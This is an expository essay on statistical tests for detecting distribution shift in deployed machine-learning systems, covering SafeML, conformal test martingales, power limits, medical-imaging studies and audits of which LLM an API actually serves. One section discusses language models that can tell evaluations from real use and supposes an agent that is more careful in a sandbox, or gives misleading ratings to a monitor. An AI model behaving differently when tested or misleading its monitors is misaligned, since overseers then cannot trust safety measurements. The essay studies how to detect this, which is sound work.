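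Pullu and colleagues then tried the methods on a table from Trendyol, the Turkish online marketplace where most of them work. They divided it into 50 consecutive blocks of about 2.75 million rows and gradually or suddenly changed an artificial label in the later blocks. KS tests and exact MMD rejected P = Q in at least 98% of the blocks they had left unaltered. They attribute the KS rejections to columns that work like identification numbers. These numbers differed between any two blocks because the team had taken the first rows of each block instead of a random sample. The rejections were correct, since the distributions did differ, but they did not show whether the label had changed.

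The approximate version of MMD did better because Pullu and colleagues based its threshold on normal variation rather than testing for exact equality. They measured the statistic over 29 unchanged blocks and raised an alarm only above the 99th percentile. When the changes reversed between 5% and 10% of the labels, the test detected 80.4% of the affected blocks, with false alarms in 3.2% of the unaffected ones. It detected almost no affected blocks when the changes reversed fewer than 0.6% of the labels. The false-alarm rate is somewhat lower than it would be on new data because it includes some of the blocks used to set the threshold.

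Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, compared publicly available monitoring software. They trained image classifiers on one collection of aerial photographs and applied them to two others, where the accuracy of one network fell from about 98% to 84% in the worse case. They ran the tests on features from the layer just before classification, using groups of 16, 32 or 64 images, and detection generally improved with larger groups. The Cramér-von Mises test, which is related to KS, detected the shift reliably even with 16 images, while another method needed much larger groups. The methods ranked differently depending on the network and the photographs. The reported detection rate covers only shifted groups, so a test that flagged every group would also have scored well.

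They also tried methods that judge one image at a time. Given a random shifted image and a random unshifted one, these methods gave the shifted image the more suspicious score only 71% to 77% of the time. A single case usually contains little evidence of a shift, so most monitors collect a group before testing.

### SafeML and distances as assurance evidence

Safety engineers have built such comparisons into safety arguments. The best-known example is SafeML, which Koorosh Aslansefat and colleagues introduced in 2020. During development, it stores the distribution of each feature for each class in the training data. In operation, it collects a batch of inputs, groups them by predicted class, and measures how far each feature's distribution is from the stored one for that class. The distances include the KS statistic and the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability would have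 to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. If the distance is below a threshold, the system accepts the model's predictions. If it is slightly above, the system can request more data, and if it is far above, a human can take over.

The original method required the user to choose the batch size and the thresholds. *Keep your Distance* (Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to set both and demonstrates it on a simulated car whose software classifies driving as safe, moderate or dangerous.

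To choose the batch size, they measured the gap between the training and test averages in standard deviations, then calculated how many samples a test would need to detect a gap of that size. The largest result was 91, which they multiplied by 1.3 and rounded to 120 frames, or four seconds of simulator output. This kind of calculation normally assumes independent samples, but frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart are almost identical, so the 120 frames contain much less information than 120 independent observations would. Detecting a shift smaller than the measured gap would also require a larger batch.

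They start the threshold at the distance between the training data and the test cases that the model got wrong. This distance was clearly larger than the one for correct cases. For one model, the average KS distance was 0.083 for wrong answers and 0.019 for right ones. They then raise the threshold in small steps and choose the value that best balances missed failures against false alarms. A failure was a batch in which the model got every frame wrong, and a success was one in which it got at least 80% right. A batch with half its answers wrong counted as neither, although a monitor in a real car would need to detect it. The balance between missed failures and false alarms was also much worse for dangerous driving than for moderate driving.

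Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, use SafeML's result as evidence when calculating risk. They simulate a convoy of automated vehicles that read speed-limit signs. For each image, SafeML computes the Wasserstein distance to the training images of the predicted class and converts it into a p-value by resampling. The result, the vehicle's speed and its distance from the one ahead all go into a Bayesian network, a model of how the probabilities of several events depend on one another. In one example, the speed and distance were acceptable, but SafeML had flagged the image. The network gave a 54% probability to the most serious state, and the vehicle switched to a cautious mode.

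This is a sensible use of an alarm, since slowing down unnecessarily does little harm. The p-values are harder to interpret because they come from comparing the colours in one image with those in thousands of images pooled together. A single photograph nearly always has a narrower range of colours than the pool, so it may well look unusual even when it belongs to the same distribution. Arshadizadeh and colleagues report that SafeML flagged some images that the classifier had read correctly and occasionally failed to flag a bad prediction. The missed errors matter more for safety, because the vehicle then relies on a sign it has misread.

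### Testing which language model is being served

The model can change while its inputs stay the same. Many developers use language models through an application programming interface (API), which sends a prompt to another company's computers and returns the answer. That company may compress the model to save money or retrain it without telling anyone. If the agent's sorting model runs on such a service, its scores may change even when P and Q match for the commands.

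Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a two-sample problem. They use MMD to compare answers from a trusted copy of the model with the service's answers to the same prompts. Their kernel counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token (a word or piece of a word). A stricter kernel counts only identical answers as similar. In theory, it can detect any difference, but long answers are almost never identical, so small samples contain no matches to count.

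In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% at s = 5% against compressed models and models with a hidden watermark. It also detected a short round of retraining more than half the time, even when the retraining used code and the prompts came from Wikipedia. It was much weaker against the mildest form of compression, which stores the model's numbers in 16 bits instead of 32.

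Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered versions of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than a dollar each. They tested at the 1% significance level and accepted either the 32-bit or the 16-bit version as genuine. Eleven services failed, meaning that at least five of ten repeated tests rejected. A service could therefore pass with four rejections, which would be extremely unlikely if it were serving the genuine model.

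In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) need only one answer per prompt from the service. For each prompt, they generate many answers with the trusted copy, score every answer by how predictable its words are to that copy, and rank the service's answer among the others. If the models are the same, the ranks across prompts should be spread evenly from lowest to highest, which they check with a Cramér-von Mises test. They report higher power than MMD and KS tests in every setting they tried, including compression, retraining and hidden instructions to ignore safety rules. Because the method works with ordinary prompts, a dishonest provider would also find it harder to recognise the test and answer it with the genuine model.

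A provider can also mix models. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) simulated a service that answers a random share of requests with a substitute model. When the substitute handled 20% of requests, the power of the MMD test fell to about 5%, which was also its significance level. The test therefore rejected about as often as it would have with no substitution.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) considers a provider that substitutes another model on only some prompts. It tests each prompt separately and combines the p-values with a formula that gives very small ones a large influence, so a few revealing prompts can outweigh many uninformative ones. *DiFR* (2025) discusses an alternative for when the provider and tester can share a seed, the number that determines a model's random choices. With the same seed, the genuine model should give almost exactly the same answer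 each time, so the tester can check individual answers instead of comparing distributions. This method requires the provider's cooperation.

### Tests that run continuously

A developer who monitors an agent will want to test more than once. If nothing changed and the weeks were independent, repeating an ordinary test each week at s = 5% would give about a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Conformal test martingales, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from conformal prediction, let the developer check after every case without this problem.

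A martingale here is the wealth over time of a gambler who bets that the cases are not exchangeable. If they are exchangeable, the game is fair and no strategy makes money on average.

1. Start with a wealth of 1.
2. When a new action arrives, compute a score for how unusual it is, such as its distance from earlier actions in the sorting model's features. Find its rank among all the scores so far, and express the rank as a number between 0 and 1. If the actions are exchangeable and ties are broken at random, these numbers are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere in that range.
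3. Before seeing the number, choose a bet whose average payout over the range is 1. For example, multiply the wealth by 1.8 if the action ranks among the most unusual fifth and by 0.8 otherwise. The average is 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.
4. Raise an alarm if the wealth ever reaches 1/s, which is 20 for s = 5%.

If the actions are exchangeable, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however long the monitor runs. This is because the game is fair, so a gambler who plans to stop on reaching 20 has an expected wealth of at most 1 on stopping. A probability above 5% would make that expected wealth more than 0.05 × 20 = 1. Because the limit covers the monitor's whole history, the developer can check the monitor as often as they like and stop at any time.

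When a shift occurs, the wealth can grow quickly. If 40% of new actions rank among the most unusual fifth, it grows by about 10% per action and reaches 20 after about 30 actions. But the same bet shrinks the wealth when there is no shift. After 1,000 actions without a shift, the wealth would typically be so low that the monitor would need more than 600 shifted actions to raise an alarm. Practical versions therefore vary their bets or restart from a wealth of 1 at intervals. Restarting helps the monitor react faster, but the 5% limit then no longer covers its whole history, and the developer can control only how often false alarms occur.

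The monitor also reacts to any lasting change in the scores, even a harmless one. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by giving more weight to earlier cases whose inputs have become more common in deployment, so that a moderate covariate shift no longer makes the new cases look unusual. The wealth should then grow only if the relation between label and input has changed, or if new inputs are too unlike the calibration data for weighting to work. A second monitor, which uses only the inputs, helps the developer tell these causes apart. The method needs labels to detect a change in the relation, and its limit on false alarms depends on how well the developer can estimate the weights.

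None of these monitors confirms that nothing has changed. If the wealth has stayed below 20 for a year, the developer has failed to reject exchangeability after every action, perhaps tens of thousands of times. Each check updates the previous wealth with a single new case, so the checks are not independent confirmations. There may have been no alarm because nothing changed. The monitor may also have missed a change because the score ignores the feature that changed, the bets were on the wrong ranks, or the wealth had already fallen too low to recover in time.

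## Statistical power and the shifts that tests miss

The probability that a test detects a shift, called its power, depends on the deployment distribution Q, even when the test, the calibration distribution P and both sample sizes are fixed. Power usually rises as Q moves away from P, but it rises faster for some kinds of change than for others, and for some it does not rise at all.

A developer who reports only that a test "has 80% power" has left out the alternative, the particular distribution Q for which the 80% holds.

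### Power against a stated alternative

In the payment example, payments are new in deployment, make up 2% of the agent's actions and raise the miss rate from 5% to 6.9%. Suppose the developer tests for a change in the share of commands that contact an outside server, which was 10% in calibration. Every payment contacts one, so the share in deployment is 0.98 × 10% + 2% = 11.8%.

With 1,000 actions on each side, the developer can expect about 100 such commands in the old sample and 118 in the new one. The difference between the two sample shares varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1.4 percentage points. A two-sided test at s = 5% rejects when the difference exceeds 1.96 standard deviations, or 2.7 points. The true difference is only 1.8 points, so the test rejects only if chance widens the gap by nearly another point. This happens about 25% of the time, so the test passes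 about 75% of the time even though the guarantee no longer holds.

If p is the old share and q the new one, the number of cases that gives 80% power is, on each side, approximately

7.85 × (p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)) / (q − p)²,

where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², with 1.96 for the significance level and 0.84 for the power. For shares of 10% and 11.8%, this is about 4,700. Because the formula squares the difference, halving the shift roughly quadruples the sample. The table applies the same calculation to other fractions of payments.

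| Payments in deployment | Commands that contact a server | Miss rate | Power with 1,000 cases a side | Cases a side for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10.5% | 5.5% | 6% | 71,000 |
| 1% | 10.9% | 6.0% | 10% | 18,000 |
| 2% | 11.8% | 6.9% | 25% | 4,700 |
| 5% | 14.5% | 9.8% | 87% | 830 |
| 10% | 19.0% | 14.5% | over 99% | 240 |

Even with unlimited deployment actions, the test's power against 2% payments would be only about 40%, because 1,000 calibration actions leave the old share uncertain by about a percentage point. But the test does not use labels, so a developer who kept the agent's logs from the calibration period can enlarge the calibration sample without paying reviewers.

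A different statistic can give a very different result. If the developer counts commands that contain the name of the payment service, they will find none in the old sample and should find about 20 in the new one. The test rejects if the new sample has at least six, so its power is above 99.9% with the same 1,000 actions. But a developer who already knew to look for that name would have little need for a test to discover that the agent was making payments.

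The choice of alternative also determines the sample size. Farhad and colleagues based the batch size of their driving monitor on the gap between their training and test data, which may be larger or smaller than the shift that would make the car unsafe. A developer can instead base the alternative on the guarantee. If the agent's owners can tolerate a miss rate of at most 6%, the smallest harmful fraction of payments is about 1.05%, and detecting it with 80% power requires about 16,400 actions in each sample.

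### The limit for rare shifts

A better statistic can help only if the deployment sample contains some of the new cases. Suppose Q is P with a fraction epsilon of the cases replaced by new ones. The probability that m independent deployment cases include none of the new ones is (1 − epsilon)^m. In that event, the sample has the same distribution as m cases from P, so the test rejects with probability at most s. Even if the test always rejects when a new case is present, its power satisfies

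power ≤ s + 1 − (1 − epsilon)^m.

This limit applies to every test with a false-alarm rate of at most s, even if the developer has labels for all the cases, knows P exactly and has a full description of the new cases.

For 2% payments and m = 1,000, the limit is irrelevant, since the sample is practically certain to include some payments. It matters a great deal in the strict variant of the example, where the permitted miss rate is 1 in 10,000. If a new kind of action makes up 1 in 10,000 deployed actions and the prediction set always leaves out its correct label, the miss rate roughly doubles, adding about 100 misses per million actions. But a sample of 1,000 has about a 90.5% chance of containing no such action, so no test at the 5% level can have power above 5% + 9.5% = 14.5%. A test that ignored the data and rejected at random one time in twenty would have 5% power.

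The developer needs about 30,000 deployment cases for a 95% chance of collecting even one of the new actions, since 0.9999^30,000 is about 5%. Detecting the shift with a test takes far more cases. If all the new actions contact an outside server, the share of actions that do so rises only from 10% to 10.009%, so the test on that share needs about 170 million cases on each side for 80% power. A reviewer who recognised a new kind of action on sight would need only one example. Methods that examine cases individually are therefore better suited to rare shifts, although they can flag only cases that look unusual on their own.

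Rabanser and colleagues make the same suggestion after finding that shifts affecting a tenth of the images were hard to detect. Their best combination detected 54% of such shifts with 1,000 images and only 66% with 10,000. The larger sample contained about 1,000 altered images, so the limit for rare shifts cannot explain the misses. Many of the alterations probably changed the classifier's probabilities too little to stand out from ordinary variation among the other 9,000 images.

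### Distributions over many categories

Suppose the developer does not know which share to test and instead sorts every command into one of K categories, then compares all the counts. Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, worked out how many cases this takes. They consider a test that has to distinguish P = Q from a total variation distance of at least d, and allow it to be wrong up to a third of the time in either situation. Up to a constant factor, the required number of cases is the larger of

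K^(2/3) / (2d)^(4/3) and K^(1/2) / (2d)².

The 2 appears because they measure distance by summing the absolute differences between the categories' probabilities, which gives twice the total variation distance. They describe a test that needs only this many cases and prove that no test can do better, up to a constant factor.

For a distance of 2%, the formula gives 4,400 samples with 50 categories, 44,000 with 5,000 and 730,000 with a million. These numbers show how the requirement grows, but a developer could not use them directly as sample sizes because the constant is unknown. An error rate of one third is also high for safety work. Reducing it to 5% multiplies the main terms by about 1.4 and 1.7, according to the formula in *Optimal Testing of Discrete Distributions with High Probability* (2020).

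The form of the test helps explain why many categories are a problem. For a category with X old cases and Y new ones, the test of Chan and colleagues adds ((X − Y)² − X − Y)/(X + Y) to a total, and it reports a difference if the total is large. A category that occurs only once in the two samples together adds (1 − 1)/1 = 0, so only categories that occur at least twice provide evidence. If the developer treats each exact command text as its own category, most texts will probably occur once, and very little evidence will be available to the test.

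A test that relies on repeats can miss a shift confined to rare categories. *Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions* (2010) describes pairs of distributions that are identical on the common categories and differ only on the rare ones. Most repeats come from the common categories, and chance variation in their counts hides the few informative repeats among the rare categories. Paul Valiant later used this idea to prove that a test needs about K^(2/3) cases when there are K categories. An agent's commands could easily follow this pattern if the agent lists and reads files as often as before but its rare commands are all different.

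These sample sizes are for distinguishing a substantial difference from exact equality, but real deployment data rarely match P exactly. Distinguishing a small, acceptable distance from a large one takes more cases. Chan and colleagues cite a result by Gregory and Paul Valiant that, for fixed distances, the number needed is proportional to K/log K instead of K^(2/3). With a million categories and leaving out the constants, that is about 72,000 cases instead of 10,000. Hore and Barber (2026) point out in *Distribution-free certificate of similarity between distributions with blurred total variation distance* that estimating the distance itself takes samples larger than K/log K.

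All of this describes the worst case. A developer who combines the commands into a few well-chosen groups can manage with far fewer, but cannot then detect changes within a group.

### Many dimensions

*On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues, 2014) shows that kernel tests such as MMD also lose power on numerical data as the number of features grows. In the early 2010s, when these tests were still fairly new, some researchers believed that they worked about as well with many features as with a few. The paper shows that this belief came partly from the design of earlier simulations.

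A typical simulation draws both samples from normal distributions with v independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1. Every feature has mean 0 in the old sample. For the new sample, the researcher might raise every mean to 1, or raise only one and leave the others at 0. Arthur Gretton and colleagues used the first design in one paper and the second in another, without justifying the choice in either. Power hardly fell as v increased under the first design, but it fell quickly under the second.

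Raising every mean makes the shift easier to detect as v grows, because each additional feature adds evidence of it. Reddi and colleagues measure this with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average strength of evidence that one case gives to somebody who knows both distributions. The divergence is v/2 when every mean changes, and 1/2 for any v when only one does. They argue that a fair comparison keeps it constant as v grows. When only one mean changes, somebody who knew which feature it was could test that feature alone, and would need about 16 cases on each side for 80% power whether v was 1 or 1,000.

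The MMD test doesn't have that knowledge. With the common default for the kernel's width, the squared MMD for the single changed feature is approximately

1 / (e × (v + 2)),

where e is about 2.718. It is 0.031 with 10 features and 0.00037 with 1,000. The accuracy with which a sample estimates MMD has a guarantee that does not depend on v, and people had taken this as a sign that the test did not suffer either. But as the true value approaches zero, an equally accurate estimate becomes less and less useful for showing that it isn't zero. In the simulations of Reddi and colleagues, power fell with v for every kernel width they tried. Too small a width made the squared MMD shrink exponentially. In one of their examples, with a different kernel and different distributions, so did the default.

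Their distributions are simple, with independent features, and they describe the work as a first step. The features of a trained network usually depend on one another, so 500 of them may behave more like 50. Even so, a developer who adds features to avoid missing a shift may have less power to detect a change in any one of them.

### What happened with medical images

Medical imaging offers a more realistic test of shift-detection methods than small pictures with added noise. Hospitals record patient characteristics, so researchers can create known shifts from real images. A classifier may also work better for some patients than for others.

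Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, used 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital group in Ontario. They drew an old and a new sample of 4,000 images each, then replaced 5% to 50% of the new sample with images from one group of patients. They applied MMD to 526 numbers for each image, 512 from a network that compresses X-rays and 14 from a classifier's disease predictions.

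The tests detected a shift when 5% of the images were replaced with ones from patients aged 18 to 35, but needed 30% for patients aged 65 and over. Part of the gap arises because adding patients from an already common group changes the population less. Patients aged 18 to 35 made up 6% of the population and those aged 65 and over 62%, so the replacements raised their shares to about 11% and 73%, or by 5 and 11 percentage points. But rarity does not explain everything, since the tests detected additional inpatients, who were already 57% of the population, more readily than additional outpatients, who were 19%. Kore and colleagues could not find the reason.

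They also varied the sample size while adding male patients. With 4,000 images in each sample, the p-value fell below 5% once men had replaced 40% of the new sample, but with 500 it never fell below 10%. If about half the patients were men to begin with, a 40% replacement raises their share to 70%. Counting the men in the hospital's records would almost certainly detect that change with 500 patients in each sample. The MMD test probably did much worse because it compared the samples on 526 numbers, most of which may have had little to do with sex. A developer who records simple facts about each case, such as the type of customer or the tool a command uses, can test those directly before turning to learned features.

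Kore and colleagues studied a natural shift, the arrival of COVID-19. Their test detected it with samples of 500 images, but after a delay. Overall, the classifier still ranked patients with a disease above those without it about as well as before, so the test detected a large change in the patients that did little apparent harm.

Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, worked with 130,486 photographs of the retina and trained a model to detect diabetic retinopathy, which can cause blindness. The model found 66% of patients whose disease was serious enough to refer to a specialist, but this share ranged from 50% to 79% across ethnic groups. The 50% comes from a group with about 1% of the images, so it may be largely due to chance. For White patients, with 11% of the images, the share was 54%. At a clinic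 that treated only White patients, the model would therefore miss nearly half of these cases instead of a third.

Koch and colleagues then simulated deployments in which all the images came from one group, and compared a classifier two-sample test, a deep kernel test and KS tests on the model's outputs. The classifier test detected the all-White deployment every time, with 100 images from each source for training and 500 for testing. With 500 for training, it also always detected a switch to lower-quality images or to patients with other diseases. These results are reassuring for shifts that replace the whole population, but a rise in a clinic's share of White patients from 11% to 20% would be much harder to detect.

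When all the deployment images came from patients of one sex, the test with 1,000 training images and 500 test images from each source rejected 4% of the time at the 5% significance level, no more often than if nothing had changed. It needed 30,000 training images to reach a rejection rate of 79%, and the other two methods never detected the shift. This is perhaps unsurprising, because doctors cannot usually tell a patient's sex from the retina. The shift also did little harm, because the model found the same share of serious cases in men and women.

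The design of the test affected detection almost as much as the shift did. With 1,000 training images and 500 test images, the classifier test detected the change in image quality every time using a standard 50-layer network, but only 18% of the time using a four-layer network. A developer who used the smaller network could not learn from a passed test that a better network existed.

In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) constructed shifts whose effects on the model they knew in advance. The last layer of their chest X-ray classifiers multiplies an image's features h by a matrix of weights W and adds constants b, giving the outputs Wh + b. If Wδ = 0, adding δ to the features leaves every output unchanged. They made six such changes in two public classifiers and ran MMD tests with 200 images in each sample. The test on the features detected all six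 changes, although none affected any predictions, and the test on the outputs detected none.

They also made the opposite kind of change, the smallest adjustment to the features that would move the outputs by a chosen amount. In the public classifiers, the test on the features detected five of the six changes. In an exploratory experiment with two other networks, it missed all six, while the test on the outputs detected the four larger ones, which also made the predicted probabilities less accurate. The adjustments were probably small compared with the ordinary variation in the features, even though they pointed in exactly the direction that affected the predictions.

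The changes were artificial, and the two public classifiers fell short of the quality threshold Badea and colleagues had set in advance, though the other two networks met theirs. Still, the results are evidence against relying on one representation. A test on many features can have high power to detect changes that don't affect the model but low power to detect some that do.

### When the model can tell a test from real use

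Ordinary classifiers usually treat similar inputs alike, so a shift too small for a good test to detect often does limited damage. This reasoning fails for a system that can detect evaluation and changes its behaviour in response, because a tiny difference between the test cases and real use can then lead to a large difference in behaviour.

Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, measured how well language models can tell evaluations from real use. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked models to classify them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an AUC of 0.83, which means it rated a random evaluation transcript as more likely to be an evaluation than a random transcript from real use 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the human comparison group reached 92%.

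An AUC gives a lower bound on the distance between the two sources. For any threshold, we can compare the share of transcripts from each source that the model rates above it. If J is the largest difference between these shares at any threshold, the AUC is at most 1 − (1 − J)²/2. An AUC of 0.83 therefore means that, at some threshold, the share of transcripts rated as likely evaluations differs between the sources by at least about 42 percentage points. The total variation distance between the sources is at least as large.

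Other calibration sets may be harder to recognise. The evaluation transcripts included well-known public benchmarks, which look unlike most people's requests. Actions from a limited release to real customers should be harder to distinguish from general use. Calibration data from a sandbox, an isolated copy of the company's systems where the agent can do no damage, might be much easier to distinguish.

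Suppose the developer uses tasks in such a sandbox to measure how often the agent runs a destructive command without permission. A two-sample test compares the wording and length of these tasks with those of customers' tasks and finds no difference. But the sandbox files contain invented names and dates, which the agent reads and the test leaves out. If the agent is more careful when the files look invented, the measured rate is too low. As with the rewritten risk policy, collecting more tasks would not help the test detect this, because wording and length have the same distribution in the sandbox tasks and the customers' tasks.

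The developer could give the test everything the agent reads and use the model's own rating as the statistic. With a difference of 42 percentage points, a test comparing the share of ratings above a preset threshold needs only about 20 cases from each source for 80% power. This works if the rating reflects the cues that affect the agent's behaviour. However, a model might respond to a cue without mentioning it when asked, or might deliberately give a misleading rating. A test on the model's internal features could still detect the difference in either case, but it would have to pick out the cue from thousands of features.

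## What a failure to reject shows

A developer whose two-sample test did not reject P = Q may want to cite the result in a safety case. The argument would go roughly like this.

1. If a harmful shift had occurred, the test would probably have detected it.
2. The test did not detect one.
3. So there is probably no harmful shift.

The first premise, which concerns the test's power, is often false. The second is easy to check if the developer reports every test they ran, not just one that passed. Even if both are true, the conclusion also depends on how likely a harmful shift was before the test.

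### The warning from medicine

Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, object to the habit of calling a clinical trial "negative" when its p-value is above 5%. The word suggests that the trial showed the treatments were equally good, when usually it only failed to show a difference.

One of their examples is a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. The researchers reportedly calculated that they needed 1,800 patients, but they studied only 100. They still concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their 95% confidence interval, the range of differences that the data do not reject at the 5% level, included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points. If one treatment had been better by the amount they considered worthwhile, the trial would have had a 5% chance of a statistically significant result. Testing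 at the 5% level gives the same chance when the treatments are equally good. A non-significant result was therefore just as probable with a worthwhile difference as without one, so it was not evidence for or against such a difference.

Weak trials can miss an effect that their combined results show clearly. Only five of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs, mostly streptokinase, found a significant benefit for heart attack patients. Together, the trials showed a 22% reduction in deaths, but Altman and Bland say that the many non-significant results long delayed recognition of streptokinase's value. The five significant results were themselves evidence of an effect, because if the drugs had done nothing, there was less than a 1% chance that five or more of 24 trials would reach significance at the 5% level.

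Liu and Gandy (2026) give the same warning about two-sample tests in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*. They write that a failure to reject gives no probabilistic guarantee that P = Q, because the test may lack power. Hore and Barber add that it does not even show that P and Q are similar.

### How much evidence a pass provides

A pass can still be useful evidence. A common measure of evidence is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. The observation favours the hypothesis under which it was more probable, and the further the ratio is from 1, the stronger the evidence.

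If there is no shift, a test with a false-alarm rate of s passes with probability 1 − s. If a stated shift has occurred, it passes with probability 1 − power. The likelihood ratio for "no shift" against that shift is therefore

(1 − s) / (1 − power).

In the payment example, a test with 1,000 actions on each side had 25% power against 2% payments. At s = 5%, a pass is 0.95/0.75, or 1.27, times as likely without the shift as with it. This ratio rises to 4.75 with 4,700 actions a side (80% power) and to 19 with about 7,800 (95% power). In the strict variant, no test on 1,000 deployment actions could have power above 14.5%, so the ratio is at most 1.11.

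To turn a likelihood ratio into a probability, the developer also needs a starting probability that the shift has occurred. Multiplying the starting odds by that ratio gives the new odds. The table lists the probability of a shift after a pass for three starting probabilities.

| Power against the shift | Likelihood ratio for "no shift" | Starting from 20% | Starting from 50% | Starting from 80% |
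|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14.5% | 1.11 | 18% | 47% | 78% |
| 25% | 1.27 | 16% | 44% | 76% |
| 80% | 4.75 | 5% | 17% | 46% |
| 95% | 19 | 1% | 5% | 17% |

Starting from even odds, a failure to reject raises the probability of "no shift" to 56% at 25% power, 83% at 80% power and 95% at 95% power. In the strict variant, the probability rises to 53% at most. Even odds may be too generous to "no shift", though. If the developer knows that many customers have just connected a payment service, a shift is much more likely from the start, and even a high-power test can leave considerable doubt.

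If a rejection is evidence of a shift, a pass is evidence against one, because the probabilities of rejecting and passing add up to one. But the two need not be equally strong. With 25% power and a 5% significance level, a rejection favours a shift by 5 to 1, while a pass counts against it by only 1.27 to 1. Taken literally, Altman and Bland's slogan is therefore too strong, but it is a good approximation for weak tests. It is exactly right when power equals the significance level s, as it does for a change of risk policy that leaves the commands the same.

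The ratios from passes on separate samples multiply. Thirteen independent passes at 25% power would give a combined ratio of more than 20, but even with no shift, the chance of passing all thirteen is only about 51%. A single test on the combined data, with 13,000 actions on each side, would have over 99% power, and a pass would give a ratio of more than 200. A developer who tests small batches and counts the passes loses evidence in the same way as the doctors who counted streptokinase trials.

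Actual null results vary just as widely in strength. *Bayesian reanalysis of null results reported in medicine* applied a related measure, the Bayes factor, to 43 null results that the New England Journal of Medicine published in 2015. The Bayes factor averages over many possible effects instead of using a single one. The evidence for no effect was strong on average but varied greatly, and larger samples generally gave stronger evidence.

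Some philosophers do not think that probabilities explain why missing evidence counts as evidence of absence. In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer rejects the view that it counts when researchers would very probably have found the evidence. Scientists who study the distant past often argue from missing evidence that they had little chance of finding, and Brewer thinks they are justified because the argument gives them a framework for investigating related hypotheses. The likelihood ratio partly avoids his objection because it only requires detection to be more probable with a shift than without one. His account could justify treating a weak pass as a reason to look for a more sensitive statistic, but a safety case needs much stronger support.

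### When harmful shifts take several forms

All these ratios compare "no shift" with one particular shift, but the argument's conclusion is about harmful shifts in general. Suppose the developer thinks a harmful shift, if there is one, is equally likely to be a payment service that accounts for 5% of actions or a rewritten risk policy. With 1,000 actions a side, the test has 87% power against the payment service and 5% against the rewritten policy, for an average of 46%. A pass then gives a ratio of about 1.8, compared with 7.3 if the payment service were the only possible harmful shift.

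A larger sample would not help much. It would raise the power against payments toward 100%, but the power against the new policy would stay at 5%, so the ratio could never exceed 2. More generally, if shifts that the test cannot detect make up a fraction u of the probability of a harmful shift, the ratio is at most 1/u. A developer who thinks one harmful shift in ten leaves the inputs unchanged cannot get a ratio above 10 from any test on inputs.

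A pass also makes undetectable shifts a larger part of the remaining risk. In the example, given a harmful shift, the probability that it is the rewritten policy rises from 50% to 88%. More testing of commands would not reduce this risk, but asking the company whether it has changed the policy might.

### Power after the result is known

Statisticians disagree about whether power is useful after the data are collected. The clearest mistake is to calculate "observed power", the power a test would have if the true difference were equal to the one in the sample. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, found articles in 19 applied journals that advocated power calculations after an experiment, and widely used statistical software reports observed power automatically.

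Hoenig and Heisey show that observed power depends only on the p-value, so it adds no information. For a one-sided test on normally distributed data, it is

1 − Φ(z_s − z_p),

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable is below a value, z_s is the rejection threshold and z_p is the observed statistic. A result exactly at the threshold has an observed power of 50%, and any pass has less. A developer using such a test can therefore never report that it passed despite high observed power.

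Observed power can also be higher when the evidence for "no shift" is weaker. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 old commands contact an outside server. If 126 of the 1,000 new ones do, the p-value is about 7%, the test passes, and its observed power is 45%. If 95 do, the p-value is about 71%, and the observed power is only 7%. Somebody who relied on observed power would consider the first pass better evidence for "no shift". But 126 is closer to the 118 expected with 2% payments than to the 100 expected without them. By the usual normal approximation, the first result favours payments by about 5 to 1, and the second favours no shift by nearly 4 to 1. Hoenig and Heisey call this the "power approach paradox".

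Replication Index's *The Use of "Post-Hoc Power" Calculations* (2026) cautions that criticisms of observed power do not apply to every power calculation made after data collection. The test's power against 2% payments is 25% whether the developer calculates it before or after the test. But the ratio of 1.27 uses only the fact that the test passed. The developer also knows the size of the gap, which matters because the two results above are both passes with 25% power but support opposite conclusions.

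High power does not remove this problem, as Greenland (2012) demonstrates with an invented trial in *Nonsignificance Plus High Power Does Not Imply Support for the Null*. Of 1,000 patients who receive a new treatment, 48 have an adverse event, compared with 32 of 1,000 who receive a placebo. The risk is 1.5 times as high, but the difference is not significant (p = 0.07). The trial has over 85% power to detect a doubling of the risk, so if we knew only that the result was non-significant, it would favour no effect over a doubling by more than 6 to 1. Yet the actual counts favour a doubling by about 2.3 to 1, because 1.5 is proportionally closer to 2 than to 1. The two ratios differ because the first is an average over all non-significant results, and this result only just missed significance.

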